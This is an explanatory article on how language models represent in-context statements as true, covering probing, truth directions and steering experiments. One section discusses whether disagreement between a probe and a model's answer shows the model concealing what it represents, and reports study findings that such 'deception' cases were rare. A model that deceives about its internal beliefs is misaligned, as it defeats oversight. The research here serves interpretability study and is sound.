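# How pretrained and instruction-tuned language models process statements in a prompt

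## Base models, instruction-tuned models and what "true" can mean in a prompt

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes what text is likely to come next. Prompts often contain statements, such as a claim that a user wants checked or a line of a story. These are in-context statements, because they appear in the prompt rather than in the text the model learned from. Whether a model represents such a statement as true or false depends on how the model's developers trained it and on what "true" means.

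A prompt might read, "The following is not true: the Lorn bridge opened in 1931. Did the Lorn bridge open in 1931?" There is no Lorn bridge, so a model must rely on the prompt alone. It cannot use stored knowledge, which is whatever it can report from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without help from the prompt. Most people would answer "No" without much thought. Whether a language model does too depends partly on its training.

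### Next-token prediction

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, step by step, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The quantity that they minimise is the average of

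$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over all positions $t$. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, the penalty at that position is about 0.69; if it gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. To produce text, the software picks a token from the final distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

A base model has had only this training. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) lists the typical sources of the training text: mostly web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic data. The training formula covers only the prediction of the next token and has no term for truth, questions or answers.

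### Layers and activations

A model computes its probabilities in stages called layers. At each layer, it has one vector, or list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. These vectors are called activations. The next layer updates them and adds information from earlier tokens. A small OLMo-2 model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has 1.48 billion weights, 16 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. The Lorn prompt has roughly 25 tokens, so a model of that size would compute about 400 vectors, or about 820,000 numbers, before producing the first word of its reply.

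In models of this kind, information flows only forwards through the text. The vector for "1931" in the bridge statement can depend on the words "not true", which come earlier, but not on the question, which comes later. A frame is wording that tells a reader how to take a statement, such as "the following is not true". If the frame came after the statement, the activations over the statement would be the same as with no frame. This matters to anyone who looks for truth in activations, usually with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from them.

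### What a base model makes of the Lorn prompt

A base model continues documents, so its output depends on what sort of document the Lorn prompt might begin. If it is a quiz with the answers printed after the questions, "No" comes next. If it is a dialogue, a second speaker might say "No" or "How should I know?". If it is a worksheet that lists one question after another, the most likely continuation is "Did the Lorn bridge open in 1932?" or a question about another bridge.

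The prompt does not settle which of these it is, and a good predictor hedges. Write $k$ for the kind of document and $a$ for a possible next token. Then

$$p(a \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k p(k \mid \text{prompt})\, p(a \mid \text{prompt}, k).$$

The prediction averages what would come next in each kind of document, weighting each kind by how probable it is given the prompt. The table shows this calculation with made-up numbers.

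| Kind of document | Weight | "No" | "Yes" | "Did" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with answers | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Dialogue | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| List of questions | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Mixture | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The 0.53 for "No" combines the model's estimate of whether the bridge opened in 1931 with its estimate of what kind of page the prompt is on, so it is not the model's confidence that the bridge did not open that year. Suppose that someone puts four other unanswered questions before the prompt, and the weights shift to 0.15 for the quiz, 0.05 for the dialogue and 0.80 for the list. "No" drops to 0.16 and "Did" becomes the most likely token. But the share of "No" within "Yes" and "No" together only falls from 86% to 84%, so the new top token does not show that the model has stopped taking the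 words "not true" into account.

Two papers formalise the idea behind the formula. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) showed that when the training text is a mixture of simple statistical sources, a model trained on it implicitly infers which hidden concept lies behind the prompt. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly assumes that each document is generated from a hidden task, which the model must infer from the document alone. Without enough context, according to the paper, the question of which next token is best is ill-posed. These results concern idealised data. They describe what a good predictor's output should look like, but do not show that a network holds a list of document kinds and weighs them.

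Still, base models do behave much as the picture suggests. Researchers who want one to play a particular speaker format the prompt so that this speaker comes next. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the prompt for a forum user is a thread with a title, the original post and some replies, and it ends right after the user's name. It contains no instruction. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an opposite example, where a base model might continue "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake".

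AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023), in *Becoming self-instruct*, tried to count such cases. They trained a classifier to sort replies into answer-like and continuation-like, then gave several models a large set of instructions. On complete instructions, 50% of the replies from LLaMA-7B, a base model, were answer-like, compared with 97% for the instruction-tuned GPT-4. Adding a short suffix from the prompt format of a tuned model raised LLaMA-7B's share to 78%. The numbers are rough, since the classifier judges only the tone of a reply, and the much older base model GPT-2 scored 70% without the suffix. But the suffix's effect is what the mixture predicts, since a few tokens of layout change the probabilities of different kinds of document.

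A base model's reply may look like an answer without being an attempt at the correct one. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistake, and they found such passages in a public training corpus. A base model could continue the Lorn prompt with "Yes. This is the usual error: the pupil has overlooked the word 'not'", which would be a good prediction. A researcher who recorded only the "Yes" would misinterpret the reply.

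Chan and colleagues also ran an experiment on 13 base models. They used 7,600 prompts of the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 counterparts in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." It follows from the first form that Sam made dinner, but nothing follows about Ann from the second. Most of the models nonetheless completed most prompts of both forms with whichever clause the prompt had not yet repeated. Chan and colleagues conclude that the valid completions were by-products of a verbal pattern. That seems right about the completions, and the "No" in the Lorn prompt might likewise come only from a tendency to follow "not true" with "No". But output alone can't show that the difference between the two forms is absent from the models' activations.

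### Instruction tuning

An instruction-tuned model starts as a base model. Its developers then train it further on pairs of a request and a good response. For $k$ such pairs they minimise

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} -\log p(\text{response}_i \mid \text{instruction}_i).$$

Supervised tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but it differs from base training in two ways. Each request and its response are placed in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Only the tokens of the response count towards the penalty, so this stage doesn't train the model to write requests. Preference tuning often follows, using examples that pair one request with a preferred response and a rejected one. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a typical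 sequence for the open model of the same name: three stages of base training, then supervised tuning on responses, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

As Hewitt and colleagues put it, the model learns, among other things, that the request is "an instruction to be followed, not a pattern to be continued". The chat template determines which kind of document in the table the model is continuing. When the Lorn prompt is in the user's turn and the assistant's turn has just opened, the only likely continuation is a reply from the assistant, rather than the list of further questions or the dialogue between strangers.

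Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this narrowing in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They computed a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, for base and tuned versions of Llama models. Tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall. The drop could be much larger at the start of a reply, in some cases from about 12 to 1.2. A base model's branching factor also fell quickly once its text began with a few words in the style of a tuned model, which suggests that the base model could already produce such replies. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave, after a request, to the right response and to a good response to a different, random request. The base model Llama-2-7B ranked the right response higher in 80.4% of cases, and its tuned version did so in 77.4%. The base model could therefore already match replies to requests,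 even though it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than any reply.

A tuned model may answer a question quoted in its prompt before the one the experimenter is asking. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that quoted a multiple-choice item, including its instruction to answer with a letter, then asked how many of a hundred readers would get the item right. Four tuned models each answered the quoted item first on 62 or 63 of 64 prompts. When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction, three of the four stopped doing so altogether. The prompts are contrived, but they resemble those in truth experiments, which quote a statement and then ask about it. An experimenter who reads only the first token of the reply may therefore be scoring an answer to a different question.

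The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot rule out that recent base models were trained on the outputs of other language models, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that developers often mix instruction data into the training text of base models. A recent "base" model may therefore assign substantial probability to the assistant's reply even before instruction tuning. In that case, comparing it with its instruction-tuned version will understate the effect of tuning.

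### Three senses of "true"

Suppose that the model does answer the bridge question and says "No". What would have made that the right answer? There are three candidates.

A statement is **true in the world** if it is in fact correct, whatever the prompt says. It is **true according to the text** if it would be correct assuming the prompt is accurate. The **expected answer** is the reply that the speaker or role in the prompt would give, which may be correct, a lie or an honest mistake.

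The three often agree, which is why experiments so easily run them together. Four short cases pull them apart.

| Prompt | True in the world? | True according to the text? | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement asserted plainly: "Lyon is the capital of France. Is Lyon the capital of France?" | No | Yes | "No" from a helpful assistant; "Yes" in a reading exercise |
| A true statement labelled false: "The following is false: Paris is the capital of France. Is Paris the capital of France?" | Yes | No | "Yes" from a helpful assistant; "No" in a reading exercise |
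| A line of fiction: "Mara rowed to the Moon and was home by noon. Did Mara row to the Moon?" | No | Yes | "Yes" |
| A character's mistaken belief: "Tom left his keys in the drawer. While he was out, Ana moved them to the shelf. On his return a neighbour asked Tom whether his keys were in the drawer. Tom said:" | No, there are no such keys | No | "Yes" |

In the first two cases the prompt contradicts the facts, and which of them the expected answer follows depends on who is replying. An instruction-tuned model that corrects the user about Lyon has still read the prompt correctly. A base model's "Yes" doesn't show that it takes Lyon to be the capital. The expected answer is clearer in the fiction case, since someone who asks about a story normally wants to know what happened in it.

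Tom's case is different because the expected answer matches neither the text nor the world. The prompt makes it plain that the keys are on the shelf, but the right prediction is still that Tom says "Yes". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, discuss a similar story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that a completion like this requires modeling what each character believes and wants. It is one example and not a measurement, but it shows why a model that predicts stories benefits from tracking at least what is true in the story and what each character believes to be true.

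The Lorn prompt is less able to separate the senses of "true". According to the text, the bridge did not open in 1931. The expected answer is also "No", whether it comes from an assistant or a quiz. In the world, the statement that the bridge opened in 1931 could be called false, because no such bridge ever opened, or neither true nor false, because there is no bridge for it to be about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), a study of activations, similarly sorts statements into true, false and neither. Using an invented bridge keeps stored knowledge out of the experiment, but a "No" doesn't show whether the model is following truth according to the text or the expected answer. Separating those two requires a speaker who is wrong. If the prompt adds a tour guide who has misread the plaque and believes the bridge opened in 1931, and the question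 is put to her, the expected answer becomes "Yes", while the answer according to the text is still "No".

Training on the next token pushes a model's output towards the expected answer, since the next token in a document is whatever its writer or speaker went on to say, but it leaves open what the model computes to produce that output. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent studies with probes have found linear subspaces, roughly sets of directions among the activations, that separate true statements from false ones. If the prompts assert all their statements plainly, this separation can't be truth according to the text, because the text asserts the false statements as much as the true ones. It could be truth in the world or what a typical writer would be likely to say, which are hard to tell apart on plain statements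 about familiar facts. Which of these three senses, if any, does a model compute, and does this differ between base and instruction-tuned models?

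## What it takes to show that a model represents a statement as true

Researchers call a direction that separates true statements from false ones, like those that Ravfogel and colleagues mention, a truth direction. Finding one is easier than showing that it has to do with truth. Four tests help, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. **Reading.** A classifier can tell true statements from false ones by their activations.
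2. **Transfer.** The same classifier still works on new topics and on negated sentences.
3. **No stand-in.** What it reads is truth, and not something that usually goes with truth, such as being commonly believed.
4. **Use.** Changing the activations along the direction changes what the model does, in the way that a change in truth should.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a similar list of five requirements. They add that the change should leave the probabilities of unrelated words alone. If a push towards "false" raises the probability of "elephant" but not of "no", it has only damaged the model.

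### Building a probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and runs each one through the model. The researcher saves one vector per statement from a middle or late layer, usually the one at the last word or the full stop, because no earlier vector can reflect the whole statement. The researcher then trains a classifier on most of the statements to predict the labels from the vectors alone, and tests it on the rest.

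Much of the later work builds on *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied Llama-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. To find where a model might represent a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then replaced its vectors, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE" when they replaced vectors over the city's name, over the end of the statement, or just before the answer. They concluded that the vectors over the end of the statement were the ones likely to represent a judgement about the whole statement.

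Their preferred probe needs almost no fitting. Write $\mu^+$ for the average activation of the true statements and $\mu^-$ for that of the false ones. Then

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x),$$

where $\theta$ is the truth direction, $x$ is a statement's activation after subtracting the overall average, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

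Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. Two true statements have activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), which average (3, 2). Two false ones have (−1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (0, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the truth direction, (3, −1). A new statement has activation (3, 3). Subtracting the overall average, (1.5, 2.5), leaves (1.5, 0.5), so the score is 3 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4. The logistic function turns 4 into 0.98, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

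Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of the two larger models along the two directions in which the activations varied most. True and false statements from a single topic separated visibly in these plots, even though each prompt contained only a statement, with no question about truth and no examples. So a base model's activations can differ between true and false statements even when the model isn't asked to judge them.

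This passes the reading test, but so does anything that distinguishes most of the true statements in the training set from most of the false ones.

### New topics and negated sentences

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about five topics and tested them on a sixth, with good results. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this with the 33-billion-weight version of the first Llama model. Accuracy on the held-out topic ranged from 69% to 97%. They then negated some of the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers.

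| Training sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences on other topics, tested on plain sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Plain sentences on other topics, tested on negated sentences | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Plain sentences on all topics plus some negated ones, tested on negated sentences | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Roughly half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The probe's score of 37% is worse than chance, which suggests that it was detecting something that stays the same when "not" reverses a sentence's truth value. Marks and Tegmark discuss one candidate, the close association between terms such as "Paris" and "France". These terms go together equally in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so a probe that detects association will classify both sentences as true.

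Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that the probes couldn't rely on association, which helps on one half of the data and hurts on the other. This improved transfer, mostly to other negated sentences. Transfer was also better in the larger models. In the two larger ones, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and their "smaller than" counterparts reached over 95% accuracy on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement shared one direction.

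The two sets of results don't fully agree, because Levinstein and Herrmann had also added negated sentences to the training data, and it helped little. Marks and Tegmark used newer models, simpler statements and linear probes, and it isn't clear which of these made the difference. But a probe trained only on sentences without negation cannot be trusted on a prompt that contains "not", as many prompts that frame a statement as false do.

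### Contrast-consistent search

The probes so far learn from labels that people wrote, and might simply learn what those people think. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without labels, contrast-consistent search. It starts from pairs of texts that can't both be right, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method adjusts a probe until its two scores behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. With $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the two texts, the loss for one pair is

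$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that satisfies the first term by giving 0.5 to everything.

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
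| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same loss, although only the first is correct about cats. The method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so researchers test the probe on some known answers and reverse its outputs if it scores below 50%.

Even after flipping, a probe with the lowest possible loss may track something other than truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach that loss. One such property is having more than three words. "Are cats mammals?" has three, so a probe for this property gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". The two scores add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero. The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. It might not be possible to read the property from the activations,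 and training might not find it. But if training does find truth, the loss doesn't explain why it found truth rather than another property.

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to detect truth, but the probes learned to detect the word "not" instead. The training data consisted of pairs of plain and negated sentences, and the researchers first subtracted each group's average to make the presence of "not" hard to detect. The probes still reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 or more and sentences with one an average score below 0.04.

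### Stand-ins for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data can't fully solve the problem for probes that use labels. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, and most such sentences are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and stated in textbooks. A probe for any of these properties would do about as well as a probe for truth. Researchers can rule out some of them, for instance by adding popular misconceptions to the test, but this requires sentences where most people are wrong and the model's stored knowledge is right. Replacing the labels with a requirement that a probe's scores for a property and its opposite add up to 1 doesn't help either, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" can also meet that requirement.

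Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't be used to separate truth from common belief, but they did test whether the truth direction just tracks the probability of the text. In their plain statements about cities, truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave to the text had a correlation of 0.85. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, since "France" is the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely non-factual text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. So the truth direction doesn't just measure how probable the text is. It could still track what a typical writer would assert, which is the main concern because the model was trained to predict what people write.

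Farquhar and colleagues showed that changing a prompt can change which feature a probe finds when it learns without labels. They tested whether such probes could distinguish positive from negative film reviews, using the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The probes did well with ordinary prompts. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of the contrast-consistent probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

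In a more natural version, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her randomly assigned opinion of the review and ended with "I think it is" and a verdict. The probes learned Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. An instruction-tuned model gave similar results, but they were clear only when the character repeated the opinion several times. In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. Instead, the prompt showed her sorting other texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then predicted her wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on everything else.

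If everyone copies Alice, her opinion is the expected answer in that prompt, so a probe that follows her opinion tracks the expected answer instead of the truth about the review. Farquhar and colleagues more cautiously point out that when Alice states her opinion, the probe might only register whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the verdict. The third experiment is harder to explain that way, because it has no stated opinion to match. Ordinary probes trained with labels worked well in all of their experiments, so the facts about the reviews were still in the activations. The unlabelled methods found whatever stood out more.

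### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two outcomes must classify every statement as true or false, including one about the invented Lorn bridge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements of this kind. They built three datasets, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words, each with about 6,500 to 8,500 statements. Each dataset contained true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labelled "neither". They compared probes on seven base models and nine tuned ones.

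A difference-of-means probe did badly here, even with a rule that let it abstain on unusual cases. In the tuned model Qwen-2.5-14B, it recognised 7% of the "neither" statements about words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains separate detectors for true, false and neither, and uses the tokens that carry the most signal instead of only the last one. They scored it by the correlation between predictions and labels, with a penalty for abstaining, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. The method scored above 0.7 in all but one combination of model and dataset.

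The detectors did worse on datasets they had not trained on, averaging 0.77 in tuned models and 0.68 in base models, and their scores depended on the training topic. Detectors trained on words scored about 0.90 on cities, while those trained on cities scored about 0.63 on words. The city-trained detectors probably learned something about geography along with truth.

The "neither" detector often worked well in early layers, before the other two detectors did. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that early layers may respond to rare or unfamiliar combinations of tokens. If so, the detector may be picking up unfamiliarity, which is another stand-in for what it is meant to detect. For example, "Staakess" is a rare combination of tokens whether or not the sentence containing it is true.

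In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, the same group (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the boundary between true and untrue statements depends on how these cases are labeled. They added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and a control set of random vectors. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else in sixteen models, both base and tuned. Then they relabeled one of the other categories as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many predictions changed.

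| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | about 5% | 12% | 41% |
| Fiction | 1% | 1% | 8–9% |
| Random vectors | 3% | 4% | 7% |

For words, the old probe classed a statement as true and the new one did not in about a third of all predictions, which accounted for most of the changes. The distances between the groups may explain this. The average distance from true statements about cities was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones. A probe can accommodate a distant group without changing much else, but a group that lies among the true and false statements shifts the probe's boundary.

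Dies and colleagues interpret the large shifts as weaknesses in how the models represent truth, which goes further than the design allows. The activations never changed, so the percentages measure how the groups lie relative to one another, not whether a model would revise any judgement. The fictional statements may also lie far from the rest simply because their names had different letter patterns. The results are still a reason for caution in experiments with invented names, because statements with such names lie in the region where a probe's boundary depends most on the choice of labels.

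### Changing the activations

A direction in a model's activations can carry information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of an investor whose uncle is reliably wrong about share prices. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along that direction and observe how the output changes.

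Marks and Tegmark did this with prompts that contained two labelled statements about Spanish words, then a third statement followed by "This statement is:". When the third statement was false, they added the truth direction to the activations at its end. In the two-number example, adding (3, −1) to the average false activation, (0, 3), gives the average true one, (3, 2). They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true statements.

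In the 13-billion model, adding the difference-of-means direction from plain and negated statements about cities to false statements scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97 in the opposite direction. These effects are large, especially since the direction came from statements about cities and was tested on statements about Spanish. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a probe, gave a direction that classified statements about as accurately but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether the model uses what the probe has found.

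The same experiment also shows that a direction can change a model's verdicts about truth without being a truth direction, so the use test can't replace the search for stand-ins. The direction that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it classified truth poorly overall. This may be partly because probability and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

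Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took true statements without their endings, such as "The city of Santo Domingo is in", shifted the last vector towards "true" or towards "false", and measured the probability of the correct ending. They counted an intervention as a success if the two shifts had opposite effects and each changed the probability in the same way as for most other statements. Success rates averaged about 80% for tuned models and 71% for base models, excluding models that scored zero, such as both versions of Gemma-2-9B. The criterion is also lenient, because it ignores the size of the effect and doesn't require a shift towards "true" to make the correct ending more likely. In some layers, that shift consistently made it less likely. The results are therefore better evidence that the direction affects the output than that it represents truth.

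### When the probe and the answer disagree

Sometimes a probe classifies a statement as false while the model answers that it is true. If the probe reads what the model represents, the model might be concealing something. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two early base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions and claims. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in every case, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, it was less than one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions, 4.5 points on science questions and over 20 points on a set of factual claims.

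Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between probe and model by how confident each was. In cases they call confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on two of the three datasets. They were more common on the factual claims, but the probe also made more errors there.

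Most of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This is unsurprising, because a probe is trained on many examples of the task, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL the same kind of training, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 higher on the factual claims, but 1.7 lower on the yes-or-no questions. Averaging the probe's and the model's predictions improved on the probe alone in four of six cases, so the model's answers contained information that the probe had missed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the probe and the model mostly reach their predictions in different ways, and they see no need to assume a hidden intent.

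These models are small and old, and each experiment used one prompt format, so the proportions may not hold for current models. But the argument applies more widely. Even a confident disagreement between a base model's answer and its activations wouldn't show that the model is concealing something. If many writers get a fact wrong, the wrong answer is a good prediction, and the activations may still separate true statements from false ones.

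### Tests for in-context statements

Most of these experiments used isolated statements and labelled them by whether they were actually true. Showing that a model represents an in-context statement as true according to the text requires labels based on what the text says. The natural design puts either "The following is true" or "The following is false" before the same sentence and tests whether a probe can distinguish the two cases from the activations over the sentence. Since the sentence is the same in both cases, stored knowledge about it can't produce the difference.

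However, a detector for the word "false" would pass that version, just as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes passed by detecting "not". The probe therefore has to work on differently worded frames, such as "It is a myth that" or "The guide was right that", and on double negatives such as "It is false that the Lorn bridge did not open in 1931". It also has to work on longer prompts, including chains of premises and conclusions, and on conversations, where its readings may even invert.

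To rule out properties that only correlate with truth, a test needs statements on which the different senses of "true" disagree. Familiar facts presented under both frames separate truth according to the text from truth in the world. A mistaken speaker, such as the tour guide, separates truth from the expected answer. Invented names should appear equally often in true and false statements, so that unfamiliarity doesn't predict whether a statement is true.

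To pass the use test, a shift in the activations should change the model's answers to questions that depend on the statement. Turning "FALSE" into "TRUE" at the end of the prompt isn't enough, because a direction for the expected answer would do the same. For example, if the prompt says it is false that the bridge opened in 1931, pushing the activations towards "true" should make the model more likely to answer "twenty years" when asked the bridge's age in 1951.

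Some claims need to pass more of the four tests than others. The reading and transfer tests are enough to show that information about the frame reaches the statement's activations. All four are needed to show that the model represents the statement as true, and not merely as something the speaker would affirm. Comparing a base model with its tuned version also requires running the same tests on the same statements in both, because a probe that works better on the tuned model may only show that tuning made truth easier to read.

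## Whether next-token prediction rewards tracking truth

The developers of a base model never tell it which sentences in its training text are true. If its activations still separate true statements from false ones, the separation probably helps it to predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues give an argument for why it would:

1. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.
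2. A model that can tell that a statement is false can therefore better predict the text after it.
3. Training rewards better prediction.
4. So training rewards telling true statements from false ones.

For example, a writer who calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. "True" here means true in the world. Step 3 only restates the training formula, so the argument depends on whether falsehoods cluster and how much detecting one improves prediction. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only what training rewards, and a model may never learn something that would lower its loss.

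### Whether falsehoods cluster

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the clustering claim on a dataset that labels whether each event mentioned in an article happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, from 2,913 articles, and 2.09% of these mentions were "certain-false". If such mentions were distributed at random, two mentions from one article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

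However, these labels record whether the text says an event happened, not whether the text is true. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge each event in *MAVEN-Fact* solely from the text, without outside knowledge. If an article reads "The rebels did not take the city", the taking of the city is labelled certain-false, although the sentence may well be true. An accurate history of failed sieges would therefore contain many certain-false events, while a hoax that asserts everything confidently would contain none. The figures show that denials cluster, but not that false statements do.

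True and false claims could still plausibly cluster by page, because writers differ in how much they know and how much they care about being right. Measuring this would require fact-checked claims grouped by source page.

### What noticing a falsehood is worth

Suppose that 80% of sources are reliable and state truths 95% of the time, while the other 20% do so only 30% of the time. Each page has one source, and once the source is fixed, its statements are true or false independently of each other. Before any evidence, the probability that a statement is true is

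$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82.$$

If the first statement on a page is true, the source is reliable with probability 0.76 / 0.82 = 0.927. The probability that the next statement is true is then

$$0.927 \times 0.95 + 0.073 \times 0.30 \approx 0.90.$$

A false first statement comes from a reliable source with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and from an unreliable one with probability 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14. The source is therefore reliable with probability 0.04 / 0.18 = 0.222, and the next statement is true with probability

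$$0.222 \times 0.95 + 0.778 \times 0.30 \approx 0.44.$$

Comparing two predictors that estimate the probability that the next statement is true shows how much tracking truth helps. One ignores the first statement and always gives 0.82. The other gives 0.90 if the first statement is true and 0.44 if it is false. After a false statement, the predictor that always gives 0.82 has an average loss of −0.444 log 0.82 − 0.556 log 0.18 = 1.041.

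| First statement | Share of pages | Loss if ignored | Loss if used |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.82 | 0.346 | 0.320 |
| False | 0.18 | 1.041 | 0.687 |
| Average | | 0.471 | 0.386 |

Using the first statement reduces the average loss per statement by about 0.09, or 18%. About three quarters of the reduction comes from the 18% of pages that begin with a falsehood. The reduction per token is much smaller, because most tokens in a statement don't depend on whether it is true. There would be no reduction if both kinds of source were equally accurate. The calculation assumes that the predictor can already tell which possible continuations are true.

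### A one-layer model that learns a truth direction

In natural text, spelling and tone also reveal an unreliable source. Ravfogel and colleagues removed such clues by training a very small, one-layer language model on artificial text. Every example has four tokens, such as "France Paris Italy Rome": a subject, an attribute, then another subject and attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the full list of attributes.

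A model that has memorised the correct pairs can predict the second attribute in two ways. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ every time. If it checks the first pair, it can be certain when the pair is correct and spread its prediction over the whole list when it isn't. As the list grows, the difference in loss approaches

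$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

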